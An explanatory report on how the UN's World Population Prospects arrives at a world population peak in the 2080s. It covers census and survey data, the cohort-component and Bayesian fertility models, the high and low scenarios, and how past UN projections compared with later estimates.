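# The UN's projected world population peak in the 2080s and the size of errors in national population estimates

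## What the UN projects and what the number rests on

The United Nations projects that world population will peak in the 2080s at a little over 10 billion and then slowly decline. The projection comes from *World Population Prospects* (WPP), a series that the UN Population Division has published since 1951. The latest edition covers 237 countries and areas from 1950 to 2100. UN agencies use the series to calculate about a quarter of the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

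People quote two dates for the peak because they use different editions of the UN's projections. The 2022 edition projects a peak of just over 10.4 billion in 2086, according to *Five key findings from the 2022 UN Population Prospects* (2022) by the research website Our World in Data. The 2024 edition projects a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The UN Population Division's own summaries give less precise dates. *World Population Prospects 2022* (2022) places the peak "during the 2080s", and *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) places it in "the mid-2080s". The 2019 edition projected no peak before 2100, when the population would be 10.9 billion and still growing slowly.

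The UN Population Division normally updates the series every two years, but in October 2026 the 2024 edition was still the latest it listed.

| | WPP 2022 | WPP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak year | 2086 | 2084 |
| Population at the peak | just over 10.4 billion | just under 10.3 billion |
| Population in 2100 | 10.4 billion | 10.2 billion |
| Chance of a peak before 2100 | about 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
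| World fertility, births per woman | 2.3 (in 2021) | 2.25 (in 2024) |

The peak years and population sizes come from the medium scenario, the UN's central projection. The 50 per cent figure for 2022 comes from *New United Nations Population Estimates and Projections*, a briefing by Population Connection, an American group that campaigns for slower population growth. The briefing also gives the UN's 95 per cent prediction interval for 2100, the range that should contain the true figure with 95 per cent probability, as 8.9 to 12.4 billion.

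In the 2024 edition, the UN's demographers put the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The projected date of the peak has changed much less. They also now expect about 700 million fewer people in 2100 than they did then. The UN Population Division attributes the change to several factors, mainly lower-than-expected fertility in some of the largest countries, especially China. There is still a one in five chance that the population will be growing in 2100, and the Division's likely range for the peak runs from the mid-2060s to 2100.

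The range is wide because the curve is almost flat at the top. On the rounded figures, the population falls by about 100 million between 2084 and 2100, or some 6 million a year out of more than 10 billion. A small change in births or deaths can therefore shift the peak by many years while hardly changing its height, which makes the projected size of about 10.3 billion more reliable than the projected date of 2084. The same flatness probably explains part of the jump from 50 to 80 per cent. In the 2022 edition the central path stayed level to 2100, so a slight downward revision was enough to give many of the simulated paths a peak.

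### Where the 8.2 billion comes from

The 2024 world population total of 8.2 billion is an estimate, the sum of national figures that demographers assemble from sources of very different quality.

In a census, officials try to record everyone in a country as of one date. If they miss 30 people in a village of 1,000 and count 10 twice, the village's total is 980. A population register is a list that officials update as people are born, die, arrive or leave. Denmark, Sweden and Israel keep such registers for everyone, according to the *Glossary of Demographic Terms* from PRB, an American population research organisation.

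In a sample survey, interviewers visit only some households and scale up the results. If they visit 50 of a village's 250 households and find 200 people, or four per household, they estimate a population of 1,000. But the figure of 250 households usually comes from the last census. Surveys are therefore good for measuring rates, such as births per woman, and much weaker for checking totals.

For the 2024 edition, the UN Population Division drew on more than seventy years of data from 1,910 censuses, 3,189 surveys, and birth and death registration in 169 countries. For 114 countries and areas, with 54 per cent of the world's people, the most recent census or register figure dated from 2019 or later. For another 100 it dated from 2009 to 2018, and for the remaining 23 it was more than 15 years old. Death records are even less complete. In 2020, the countries that registered at least 90 per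 cent of deaths, with age and sex, accounted for only 35 per cent of all deaths in the world.

An estimate is a figure for the present or the past that demographers build from data. If a village had 1,000 people in 2014 and has since had 100 more births than deaths and no migration, its estimated population for 2024 is 1,100. A projection is a figure for the future, calculated from a starting estimate and some assumptions. If we assume the next ten years will resemble the last ten, the village's projected population for 2034 is 1,200. In the 2024 edition of the UN's World Population Prospects, estimates run to 1 January 2024 and projections begin there. The UN Population Division calculates each mid-year figure by averaging the January figures on either side, so its 8.2 billion for 2024 is the average of an estimate for January 2024 and a projection for January 2025.

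### The balancing equation

What holds these sources together is an accounting rule that demographers call the balancing equation. The methodology report for the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) has it in this form, for a step of one year:

P(t+1) = P(t) + B − D + NM

P(t) is the population on 1 January, P(t+1) the population a year later, B the births during the year, D the deaths, and NM net migration, which means arrivals minus departures. Take a country of 10 million people where, in one year, women have 300,000 babies, 80,000 people die, 30,000 people arrive and 50,000 leave. Net migration is −20,000, and the next population is

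10,000,000 + 300,000 − 80,000 − 20,000 = 10,200,000.

The UN's demographers repeat this step for each year until 2100, separately for each age and sex. For the world as a whole, the migration term drops out because one country's emigrants are another's immigrants, and the Division adjusts its migration figures to sum to zero. World population therefore changes only by births minus deaths, and it peaks when deaths catch up with births.

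The UN also applies the equation to the past. For each country, the Division starts from a population for 1950, applies its best figures for births, deaths and migration, and compares the result with each census along the way. The two often disagree. Suppose the country above holds a census at the end of the year and counts 10.1 million people where the equation gives 10.2 million. There may have been fewer births or more deaths than were recorded, another 100,000 people may have left without being recorded, or the census may have missed about 1 per cent of the population. The equation balances equally well with any of these explanations.

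Analysts at the UN Population Division settle such cases with whatever other data they can find. Some countries run a post-enumeration survey, a second, independent count of sample areas soon after the census. Vaccination records, school enrolment and voter rolls can set a lower limit on the size of particular age groups. The analysts then adjust births, deaths, migration, the census figure or even the starting population, and repeat the calculation until the figures agree.

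This procedure is sensible, but it makes the UN's figure for a country's present population a reconciliation that involves judgement. The Division revises its figures for the past as well as the future in each new edition. Few countries record departures well, so the Division estimates migration partly from the gap between the equation's result and the census counts. If nobody spots a census undercount, the missing people can therefore be counted as emigrants.

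### Fertility, replacement and momentum

The births in the equation depend on how many women of childbearing age there are and how many children they have. Demographers summarise how many children women have with the total fertility rate, the average number a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. If one in ten women in their twenties has a baby each year, one in twenty women in their thirties does, and nobody else does, the rate is 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. Actual women may not live through those rates, so the figure can dip when women are only postponing having children. The UN Population Division puts the world's rate at 2.25 in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990.

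Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman at which each generation just replaces itself. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so 100 women need 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus a few more to make up for girls who die before they can have children. Replacement fertility is therefore about 2.1 where few people die young, and closer to 2.3 where one girl in ten dies before having children. For the whole world it is somewhat above 2.1, so today's fertility rate of 2.25 is closer to replacement than the usual comparison with 2.1 suggests.

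A population with many young people keeps growing for a while after fertility falls to replacement level, because those young people have yet to have children. Demographers call this population momentum. Suppose a village has 100 old people, 200 adults and 300 children, and from now on each generation has exactly as many children as it has members. A generation later, the old have died and the village has 200 old people, 300 adults and 300 children, so its population has grown from 600 to 800. After another generation it reaches 900 and stops growing.

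The United Nations' *The impact of population momentum on future population growth* (2017) applies the same calculation to the world, assuming that fertility in every country moves to replacement immediately, death rates stay constant and nobody migrates. World population still rises from 7.4 billion in 2015 to 8.9 billion in 2050, and levels off at around 9 billion. In the 2024 edition of its projections, the UN Population Division attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79 per cent of the growth it expects by 2054, to momentum, and another 19 per cent to longer lives. Fertility contributes almost nothing because the world average stays close to replacement over that period.

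### How many people now, and how many children later

The projected peak in the 2080s depends on how many people are alive today, how old they are, and how many children they and their descendants will have. Death rates matter too, but the Division names the number of future births as one of the main sources of uncertainty.

Errors in the starting population and errors in assumed fertility affect the projection differently. Suppose the UN's population figure for a country is 3 per cent too high at every age, and its birth, death and migration rates are right. The projection for 2084 will then also be 3 per cent too high. An error in assumed fertility starts at zero and compounds with each generation. If women have 2.0 children where the demographers assumed 2.1, the next generation is about 5 per cent smaller than projected, the one after that 9 per cent, and the third 14 per cent. Errors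 in the headcount, particularly of girls and young women, therefore matter more in the near term, but errors in fertility can easily outweigh them by the end of the century.

The population count and the fertility rate are not fully independent, because the rate is calculated by dividing births by the number of women. Suppose a country registers every birth but has 5 per cent fewer women than its official figure. Dividing births by the official figure gives a fertility rate that is too low, but multiplying that rate by the same figure gives the right number of births. In a country without good registration, demographers take the rate from a survey that asks women about their children. That rate may be accurate, and multiplying it by too many women then gives too many births. An inflated headcount therefore distorts the projection more where registration is poor.

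In 63 countries and areas, including China, Japan, Germany and Russia, the population had already peaked by 2024. They have 28 per cent of the world's people but accounted for only 11 per cent of births that year, and the UN Population Division expects their combined population to shrink by 14 per cent over thirty years. In another 126 countries and areas, the Division expects the population to keep growing through 2054, by 38 per cent in total. This group includes India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, as well as the countries with the highest fertility, such as Niger, Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Whether the world's population peaks in the 2060s or is still growing in 2100 depends mostly on what happens in this group.

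## How the UN model arrives at a peak in the 2080s

The UN's demographers project the population of each of 237 countries and areas separately, then add up the results. The total is largest in 2084. For each country, they take a starting population and carry it forward one year at a time to 2100, using rates of birth, death and migration for each year. The yearly calculation is accounting, but the rates have to be forecast, and the birth rates matter most.

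### Ageing a population one year at a time

The projection starts from a table of the population on 1 January 2024, with a row for each year of age and a column for each sex. The UN Population Division keeps rows up to age 130 but publishes everyone aged 100 or more as one group.

To move the table forward, the Division uses the cohort-component method, as it has since its 1963 edition. A cohort here is a group of people of the same age, and the components are births, deaths and migration. Each year the survivors in every row move up one year of age, the year's babies fill the row for age 0, and the net migrants join at the end. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, set out the calculation for women. With one-year age groups it is:

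W(a, t+1) = W(a−1, t) × S(a−1, t) + M(a, t)

W(0, t+1) = M(0, t) + Σ W(a, t) × B(a, t)

Here W(a, t) is the number of women aged a at the start of year t, S(a, t) is the share of them who survive the year, and M(a, t) is net female migration into age group a during the year. B(a, t) is the number of daughters born during the year per woman aged a, counting only those alive at the end of it. Σ means the sum over all ages. The calculation for men is the same, except that births are still calculated from the number of women.

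If a country has 100,000 women aged 30, 99.9 per cent of them survive the year and 200 more arrive than leave, it will have 100,100 women aged 31 a year later. If the original 100,000 have an average of 0.1 babies each that year, they add 10,000 babies, of whom about 4,880 are girls. The UN Population Division does this calculation for every age and repeats it year by year, 77 times in all, to reach 1 January 2101.

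The method requires births by the mother's age, so the Division splits each projected total fertility rate over the ages 10 to 54. For most countries it blends the national trend with a standard pattern taken from low-fertility countries where the average age at childbearing is between 30 and 32. Later motherhood lengthens generations, so fewer fit into a century. There are about 3.1 generations in a century if the average age at childbearing is 32, compared with 3.6 if it is 28.

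### A toy world with three age groups

A cruder version of the same method shows why the peak date is so sensitive. Suppose 4.0 billion people are aged 0 to 29, 3.0 billion are 30 to 59 and 1.2 billion are 60 to 89, which is roughly the world today. Suppose also that everyone dies at 90 and that replacement fertility is exactly 2.0. In each 30-year step, the youngest group grows up and has its children.

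At a fertility rate of 1.6, each generation is 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8 times as large as its parents' generation. In the first step, the 4.0 billion have 3.2 billion children and the oldest 1.2 billion die, so the total is 3.2 + 4.0 + 3.0 = 10.2 billion. In the second step, the 3.2 billion have 2.56 billion children and the oldest 3.0 billion die, so the total falls to 9.8 billion.

| Total population (billions) | Fertility 1.6 | Fertility 1.8 | Fertility 2.0 |
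|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 2054 | 10.2 | 10.6 | 11.0 |
| 2084 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| 2114 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 12.0 |

The population peaks in 2054 at a fertility rate of 1.6 children per woman, and a generation later, in 2084, at a rate of 1.8. The date is this sensitive because births and deaths are close to each other in the second step. Deaths are 3.0 billion in both cases, because the people who will die are already alive. Births are 2.56 billion at 1.6 and 3.24 billion at 1.8, and they would equal deaths at a rate of about 1.73.

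The toy model exaggerates the jump because its possible peak years are 30 years apart. Its population also grows too fast because nobody dies young. But the real projection has the same structure, and its births and deaths are also close in number near the peak.

The column for 2.0 is pure momentum. Each generation exactly replaces itself, and the population still grows by 3.8 billion.

The UN Population Division uses a similar method to measure momentum in the real world. Its demographers start with the momentum run, which assumes replacement fertility, constant death rates and no migration. In the second run death rates fall as projected, in the third fertility also follows its projected path, and the last run adds migration. The change in total population from one run to the next is the contribution of the component just added. This method produces the figure of 79 per cent for momentum's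 share of growth to 2054.

Momentum works through the number of potential mothers. There were nearly 2.0 billion women aged 15 to 49 in 2024, and the Division expects that number to peak at about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. Population growth until the middle of the century is therefore fairly certain. How long it continues after that depends on the fertility of women who are now small children or whose mothers have yet to be born.

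### How fast fertility falls

Demographers have argued for decades about why fertility declines. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2011) list possible causes in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*, including economic development, education, lower child mortality, contraceptive programmes and changing ideas. Demographers agree much more about the shape of the decline, and the three-phase fertility model that this team built for the UN uses only the shape.

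- Phase I is the period before the decline, with fertility often around 6 or 7 births per woman. Every country has now left it.
- Phase II is the fertility transition, in which the rate falls to replacement level or below.
- Phase III is the period after the transition, when fertility fluctuates at a low level and may partly recover.

The UN's demographers date the phases by fixed rules. Phase II starts at the last high point before the fertility rate declines, or before 1950 if a country's rate has stayed under 5.5 births per woman since then. Phase III starts when the five-year average has risen twice in a row while below 2, as it would with averages of 1.50, 1.55 and 1.60. By 2023, 39 countries and areas had qualified for Phase III, among them China, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States. South Korea, with fewer than 0.75 births per woman, had not qualified and still counts as a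 country in transition.

In phase II, the expected yearly decline depends on the current level of fertility. It is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the end. Alkema and colleagues describe this with a double-logistic function, which is the difference between two S-shaped curves:

g(f) = d ÷ (1 + exp[−(2 ln 9 ÷ Δ3) × (f − Δ4 − 0.5 Δ3)]) − d ÷ (1 + exp[−(2 ln 9 ÷ Δ1) × (f − U + 0.5 Δ1)])

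The symbols are:

- f is the current total fertility rate, and g(f) is the expected fall over the next period.
- d is the maximum pace of decline.
- U is the fertility rate at which the decline begins, and equals Δ1 + Δ2 + Δ3 + Δ4.
- Δ1 is the stretch of fertility levels over which the decline speeds up, from about a tenth of d to more than 0.8 d.
- Δ2 is the stretch over which it runs at close to full speed.
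- Δ3 is the stretch over which it slows down again.
- Δ4 is the level at which the pace has dropped back to a tenth of d.
- exp is the exponential function and ln 9 is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. It is there to make the pace come out at a tenth of d at both ends.

At very high fertility, both curves are close to d and cancel out, so there is hardly any decline. At intermediate fertility, the second curve has dropped to almost zero while the first is still close to d, so the decline is close to d. At low fertility, both curves are close to zero, so there is again hardly any decline.

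In an invented country where d is 0.12 births per year, Δ1 and Δ3 are 2.0, and Δ2 and Δ4 are 1.5, the decline starts at 7.0.

| Fertility rate | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in one year | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Fertility in this country takes about 37 years to fall from 6.0 to 2.5 births per woman. If d were 0.08 and everything else stayed the same, the fall would take about 55 years.

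No real country follows such a curve exactly, so the model has a random part:

f(t+1) = f(t) − g(f(t)) + e(t)

e(t) = φ × e(t−1) + ε(t)

Here e(t) is the departure from the curve in year t, ε(t) is a new random shock with an average of zero, and φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's departure that carries over. Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, added φ when they adapted the model from five-year to one-year steps. They had found that departures in neighbouring years had a correlation of about 0.7 in some large countries. If φ is 0.7 and a country's fertility falls by 0.05 more than the curve implies in one year, it will, on average, fall by 0.035 more than the curve implies the next year. Departures in the same direction therefore tend to come in runs, which widens the range of possible futures.

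### Borrowing from other countries

The curve has five parameters, and a single country provides little data to fit them. Alkema and colleagues used five-year periods and had at most 11 observed declines per country, often fewer. The record of a country early in its transition shows little about how fast the decline will eventually become.

Their solution is a Bayesian hierarchical model. In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a probability distribution for an unknown quantity and updates it with data. In the hierarchical version the starting distribution comes from the other countries:

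θ(c) ~ h(ψ)

θ(c) stands for the five parameters of country c. The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", h is a distribution that covers the whole world, and ψ stands for the numbers that fix its centre and spread. The demographers estimate ψ and all the θ(c) together. Each country's estimate is then in effect a weighted average of its own record and the world pattern, and a country with a short or noisy record leans more on the world.

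A simplified case with one parameter shows how the model weights a country's own data against the world average. Suppose the maximum pace d averages 0.12 across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.03. One country's own data give an estimate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.06. The weight on its own data is 0.03² ÷ (0.03² + 0.06²) = 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.136. If a longer record reduced the standard error to 0.02, the weight would be 0.69 and the combined estimate 0.175.

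The model has no regional level between the country and the world. Alkema and colleagues considered adding one but decided against it because neighbouring countries can differ a lot. For example, fertility fell quickly in Zimbabwe but slowly in Mozambique.

This is a clear improvement on the UN's earlier practice, in which an analyst picked one of three preset curves for each country. It still assumes that countries now in the middle of the transition will behave like those that went through it earlier. The formula does not include schooling, contraception or income. The Division acknowledges that fertility could fall faster than projected if girls' education and access to family planning improve faster than in the past, and more slowly if that progress stalls.

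Past fertility rates are uncertain too. About 80 of the world's roughly 200 countries have long-standing, high-quality birth registration, according to *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections* (Liu and Raftery, 2018). In the others, demographers rely heavily on surveys, some of which have badly underestimated fertility in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Liu and Raftery therefore treat each published figure as the true rate plus a bias and a random error, whose sizes depend on the type of source. The simulations then start from a range of possible present-day rates instead of one. The Division has used this extension since its 2022 edition.

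The method estimates each source's bias by comparing it with the UN's own past figures, which are assumed to be right on average. If UN analysts have misjudged a country's fertility for years, the correction cannot detect the error.

### The assumed rebound

Once a country is in phase III, the model changes. Fertility now drifts towards a long-run level, with random fluctuations:

f(t+1) = μ + ρ × (f(t) − μ) + ε(t)

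μ is the country's long-run average, ρ is the share of the gap to that average that remains after one period, and ε(t) is again a random shock. A country below its μ will tend to rise, and this is the source of the UN's "rebound".

The projection depends heavily on μ, the long-run fertility level, and its value has come down a lot. In the 2008 edition, the UN raised fertility in low-fertility countries by 0.05 births every five years until it reached 1.85, then held it constant. In the version that Raftery and colleagues describe, μ was 2.1 for every country in phase III. The current version estimates a separate μ for each country, again drawn from a world distribution, and only requires the world average of μ to be no higher than 2.1. For the 39 countries and areas already in phase III, the average fertility rate in 2100 is projected to be 1.62, with a 95 per cent prediction interval from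 1.33 to 1.85.

Fertility drifts slowly toward μ. Raftery and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.89 per five-year period. With that value and a μ of 1.62, a country with a fertility rate of 1.0 today would reach 1.07 after five years and 1.51 after 75.

In the medium scenario, fertility in the 63 countries and areas whose populations have already peaked rises gradually to 1.4 births per woman by 2100. This is lower than 1.62 mainly because the 1.62 gives every country equal weight, whereas China has more than half of the group's people. The Division expects fertility to rise because couples in these countries will, with time, have better social and economic opportunities to have the children they want, but it does not expect a return to replacement level. For the 24 of them with fewer than 1.4 births per woman, it estimates that the chance of reaching 2.1 within 30 years ranges from 0.1 per cent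 or less (China and South Korea) to 1.5 per cent (Jamaica). The projection implies about 1.8 births per woman worldwide in 2100, the highest of the three projection systems compared in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026).

The Division's main evidence for the rebound is that fertility has risen from low levels in many countries in Europe and East Asia, though it notes that this has not happened everywhere. The rule for phase III makes this evidence look somewhat better than it is, because a country enters the sample only after its fertility has risen twice. Countries where fertility fell and stayed down therefore have no influence on the estimates of μ. Later falls in countries that did qualify do count, which has probably helped to bring the average down from 2.1. Birth registrations since 2024 provide a first test of the assumed rebound.

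The sample also affects projections for countries outside the 39. Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2017) explain in *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* that countries yet to reach phase III have no record from which to estimate μ, so they take the world value. The fertility levels at which Nigeria and India are assumed to settle, decades from now, are therefore based largely on Europe's recent history.

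In countries whose populations have already peaked, the rebound in fertility has a limited effect on the world total because the Division expects the number of women of childbearing age there to fall by a third by 2054. If fertility rose from 1.2 to 1.4 births per woman over the same period, each woman would have 17 per cent more children, but births would still fall by 22 per cent.

### Deaths and migration

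The life expectancy model is built like the one for phase II of fertility. For women it is:

L(t+1) = L(t) + G(L(t)) + e(t)

L(t) is life expectancy at birth in year t, e(t) is a random departure, and G is the expected yearly gain, again a sum of two S-shaped curves. Gains are small when life expectancy is very low, grow as countries reduce infant deaths and infectious diseases, and shrink again once most deaths occur in old age. In the long run, the Division assumes that women's life expectancy rises by about 1.25 years per decade, because the highest recorded age at death among women in countries such as Sweden and Norway has risen at that pace since around 1970. It calculates men's life expectancy by subtracting a projected gap from women's. Worldwide, life expectancy is projected to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054.

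The UN's demographers override the model's life expectancy projections fairly often. They found the results too optimistic for 56 countries and areas, including Nigeria, Brazil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and too pessimistic for 24, including Japan and Pakistan. For these countries they restricted the projected curve using the record of the best performers in the same region. In many of the 56, rapid recent progress against child deaths had led the model to project implausibly long lives by 2100.

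Migration is the hardest component to project, and the Division says any long-range assumption about it is "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect". The 2024 edition is the first to project migration with a probabilistic model. The model has the same form as the one for phase III, with each country's net migration rate drifting towards a long-run average. Analysts set some values by hand. For Ukraine, they assume two thirds of the refugees will return by 2026.

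Migration can slightly affect the projected world total, even though arrivals and departures cancel out worldwide. The projection applies one set of birth rates to all women in a country, so a woman who moves from Niger to Italy is projected to have children at Italian rates from the following year.

### From 2,000 futures to one line

For each country, the Division draws 2,000 possible paths each for fertility, life expectancy and migration. It combines them into 2,000 sets and runs the cohort-component method on each set. It then adds up the countries to get 2,000 possible paths for world population.

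To find the 95 per cent prediction interval for a given year, the UN drops the lowest 50 and the highest 50 of the 2,000 totals and takes the range of the remaining 1,900. Dropping 200 at each end gives the 80 per cent interval. The chance of a peak this century is the share of the 2,000 futures in which the world population peaks before 2100, so an 80 per cent chance means that it does so in about 1,600 of them.

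Errors in different countries can cancel out when national populations are added up, but they cancel less if they are positively correlated. For 100 countries of equal size, each with a typical error of 10 per cent, the typical error in the total is only 1 per cent if the errors are independent, but about 4.6 per cent if each pair of countries has a correlation of 0.2. The Division therefore builds some correlation into the fertility paths of different countries, depending on whether they share a border, a continent or a former colonial power.

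The demographers produce the medium scenario in a separate run of the cohort-component method, using the average of the fertility paths, the average of the life expectancy paths and the median of the migration paths. That run peaks in 2084, which is not necessarily the middle of the peak dates in the 2,000 futures.

The intervals cover uncertainty about future births, deaths and migration, and since 2022 they have also covered uncertainty about past fertility. But all 2,000 projected futures start from the same headcount.

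### The high and low scenarios

The UN also publishes a "high" and a "low" scenario, which people often mistake for the edges of a likely range. In the high scenario, every country has 0.25 more births per woman than in the medium one from 2024 to 2028, 0.4 more from 2029 to 2033 and 0.5 more from 2034 on. The low scenario subtracts the same amounts. All three scenarios use the same death rates and migration assumptions.

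The UN's high and low scenarios set fertility half a child above or below the medium projection. The half child does not come from data, and the UN attaches no probability to either scenario. It is also the same for every country, although it is 8 per cent of a fertility rate of 6.0 and two thirds of a rate of 0.75. The resulting range can happen to look sensible for a single country. Raftery and colleagues found that in Egypt the high and low fertility paths roughly matched the edges of the 80 per cent prediction interval. For the world, the two scenarios are much more extreme, because fertility would have to be that far above, or below, the medium projection in every country at once and stay there for the rest of the century.

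In the toy world, the population in 2084 is 10.8 billion with fertility of 1.8 children per woman, 13.9 billion with half a child more, and 8.3 billion with half a child less. These totals show how much the population depends on fertility, but not how likely each outcome is.

### The countries that set the date

China has the largest projected population decline of any country. In the medium scenario, it loses 204 million people by 2054 and 786 million by 2100, more than half its present population. In the same scenario, world population grows by about 2.0 billion between 2024 and 2100, so the population outside China grows by about 2.8 billion.

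Nearly all of that growth comes from the 126 countries and areas that the UN Population Division expects to grow beyond 2054. Broadly, some, such as India, grow because their populations are young, some, such as the United States, grow through immigration, and others grow because women still have many children. In about a fifth of the 126, almost all in sub-Saharan Africa, women had four or more births on average in 2024. The Division projects that the populations of nine countries and areas, including Angola, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, will double by 2054.

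High-fertility countries matter most for the date of the peak because they are on the steep part of the double-logistic curve, where a small difference in the pace of fertility decline adds up over decades. The invented country above took 37 or 55 years to complete the same decline, depending on its maximum pace. Compared with what the Division expected a decade earlier, the 2024 edition shows that fertility had fallen slightly faster in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia, and more slowly in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Yemen.

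The projection is less uncertain for countries whose populations have already peaked. The Division expects their annual births to fall from about 15 million in 2024 to 11 million in 2054, with a 95 per cent prediction interval from 8.2 to 14.6 million. Even at the top of that range, they would have fewer births than in 2024.

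## How earlier projections compared with what happened

The UN has projected world population since 1951, so demographers can check the older projections against later estimates. UN forecasts of the world total in 2000 tended to be too high, mostly by a few per cent, but forecasts from the early 1950s and the early 2000s were too low.

The usual measure is the percentage error:

error = 100 × (projection − later estimate) ÷ later estimate

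A projection of 6.28 billion has an error of +3.6 per cent if the later estimate is 6.06 billion. The bias is the average of many such errors with their signs kept, and it shows whether projections tend to be too high or too low. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and shows the size of a typical miss. For example, errors of +10 and −10 per cent have a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of 10 per cent.

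### World totals

Hannah Ritchie's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (Our World in Data, 2023) compared UN projections going back to 1968 with the UN's 2022 estimates. Most of the world totals were within 1 or 2 per cent, and none was out by more than 5 per cent. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) examined UN forecasts of world population in 2000. Every forecast since 1958 was too high, by between 1 per cent (the 1996 forecast) and 7 per cent (the 1968 forecast), and the average error was 2.8 per cent.

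The two results differ partly because the UN later raised its estimate of the population in 2000. The Council used the UN's 1998 figure of 6.06 billion, which the UN had raised to about 6.15 billion by 2022. Against the higher figure, the average overshoot falls from 2.8 to about 1.3 per cent, the 1968 error falls from 7 to between 5 and 6 per cent, and the 1996 forecast is slightly too low. The UN also changed its published estimate for 1950 seventeen times between 1951 and 1996, thirteen times upwards. Some of the apparent overstatement in old forecasts therefore came from underestimates of the actual population.

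*How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* (Keilman, 1998) compared a dozen UN forecasts made between 1951 and 1988 with the UN's later figures for 1950 to 1990. It found that the earliest forecasts started from too small a population and then assumed too little growth. China's 1953 census led the UN to raise its starting figure for the country by 100 million, about 4 per cent of the world total at the time. Ritchie notes that forecasts from the 1950s were often out by more than 10 per cent.

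The much later 2002 edition of the UN's World Population Prospects also ran low. *World Population to 2300* (2004), which extends that edition, projects 7.85 billion people in 2025. The UN now puts the 2024 population at 8.2 billion, so the projection was at least 4 per cent too low after little more than twenty years. The 2010 edition came closer. It had the world passing 8 billion in 2023, according to UN News' *Global population to pass 10 billion by 2100, UN projections indicate* (2011), and later UN estimates put that in late 2022. The Overpopulation Project's *The imaginary world of Earth4All's low population projections* claims more broadly that UN editions of the past decade persistently underestimated recent world population. The source is a campaign group, but the errors in the 2002 and 2010 editions were in the same direction.

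| Edition | Year projected | Projection (billions) | Later UN estimate (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2000 | 6.28 | 6.15 | +2% |
| 1968 | 1980 | 4.46 | 4.44 | +0.5% |
| 1968 | 2000 | about 6.5 | 6.15 | +5 to +6% |
| 2002 | 2025 | 7.85 | more than 8.2 | at least 4% too low |

A close match can be partly luck. Keilman found that growth in the 1968 forecast was too slow until 1975 and too fast afterwards, so the projected line crossed the actual one in 1980. The error of half a per cent for 1980 was therefore measured near the crossing point. The 1958 forecast followed a similar pattern. From 1950 to 1990 it overstated births by an average of 5.5 a year per 1,000 people and deaths by 7.0 per 1,000. It overstated deaths more than births until the mid-1970s, and births more than deaths after that.

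The longest of these tests spans 42 years, but the projected peak in 2084 is 60 years after the 2024 edition. The good record for world totals therefore comes from projections over shorter periods than the one to the peak.

### Errors for countries, regions and ages

Projections for single countries have been much less accurate. The National Research Council averaged the absolute errors in ten sets of country projections that international agencies and the US Census Bureau made between 1974 and 1992. The average error was 4.8 per cent five years ahead, and it grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every further five years. The Council also estimated how much of the bias came from baseline error, the gap between the estimated and true population at the start of the projection.

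| Years ahead | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, all countries | 5% | about 7% | about 12% | 17% |
| Share of the bias explained by baseline error | at least 60% | about 40% | about 20% | about 10% |

A few very bad projections raise these averages. The median error was only 2 per cent at five years and rose by about 2 percentage points with every further five years. The starting populations were wrong by about 3 per cent on average, although this error had fallen to 2 per cent in forecasts from the early 1990s.

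Better methods seem to have improved forecasts less than one might expect. UN forecasts clearly improved between the late 1950s and the late 1960s, when the error in projected growth rates fell by about a third. The Council compared later forecasts of equal length and found only weak signs of further improvement. Recent forecasts looked better mainly because they had been tested over fewer years. Keilman found a clear trend towards greater accuracy, but his period includes the very poor forecasts of the early 1950s.

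Accuracy also varied with a country's population size and region. Twenty years ahead, the average error was 19 per cent for countries with under a million people and 4 per cent for those with 100 million or more. Errors were smaller for industrial countries than for developing ones. They were largest for the Middle East and North Africa, where projections 25 years ahead were wrong by almost 25 per cent on average, mainly because forecasters did not foresee migration such as the flow of workers to the oil states. Across all countries, forecasters predicted the direction of net migration correctly in only 60 per cent of cases.

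The table gives the average errors Keilman found in UN projections for 1950 to 1990, by region, converted to yearly births and deaths per 1,000 people. A plus sign means the UN projected too many.

| Region | Births | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Asia | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| Europe | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Soviet Union | +0.9 | −1.5 |
| Northern America | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Latin America | +3.3 | +0.8 |
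| Oceania | +1.9 | +0.2 |
| World | +2.0 | +2.2 |

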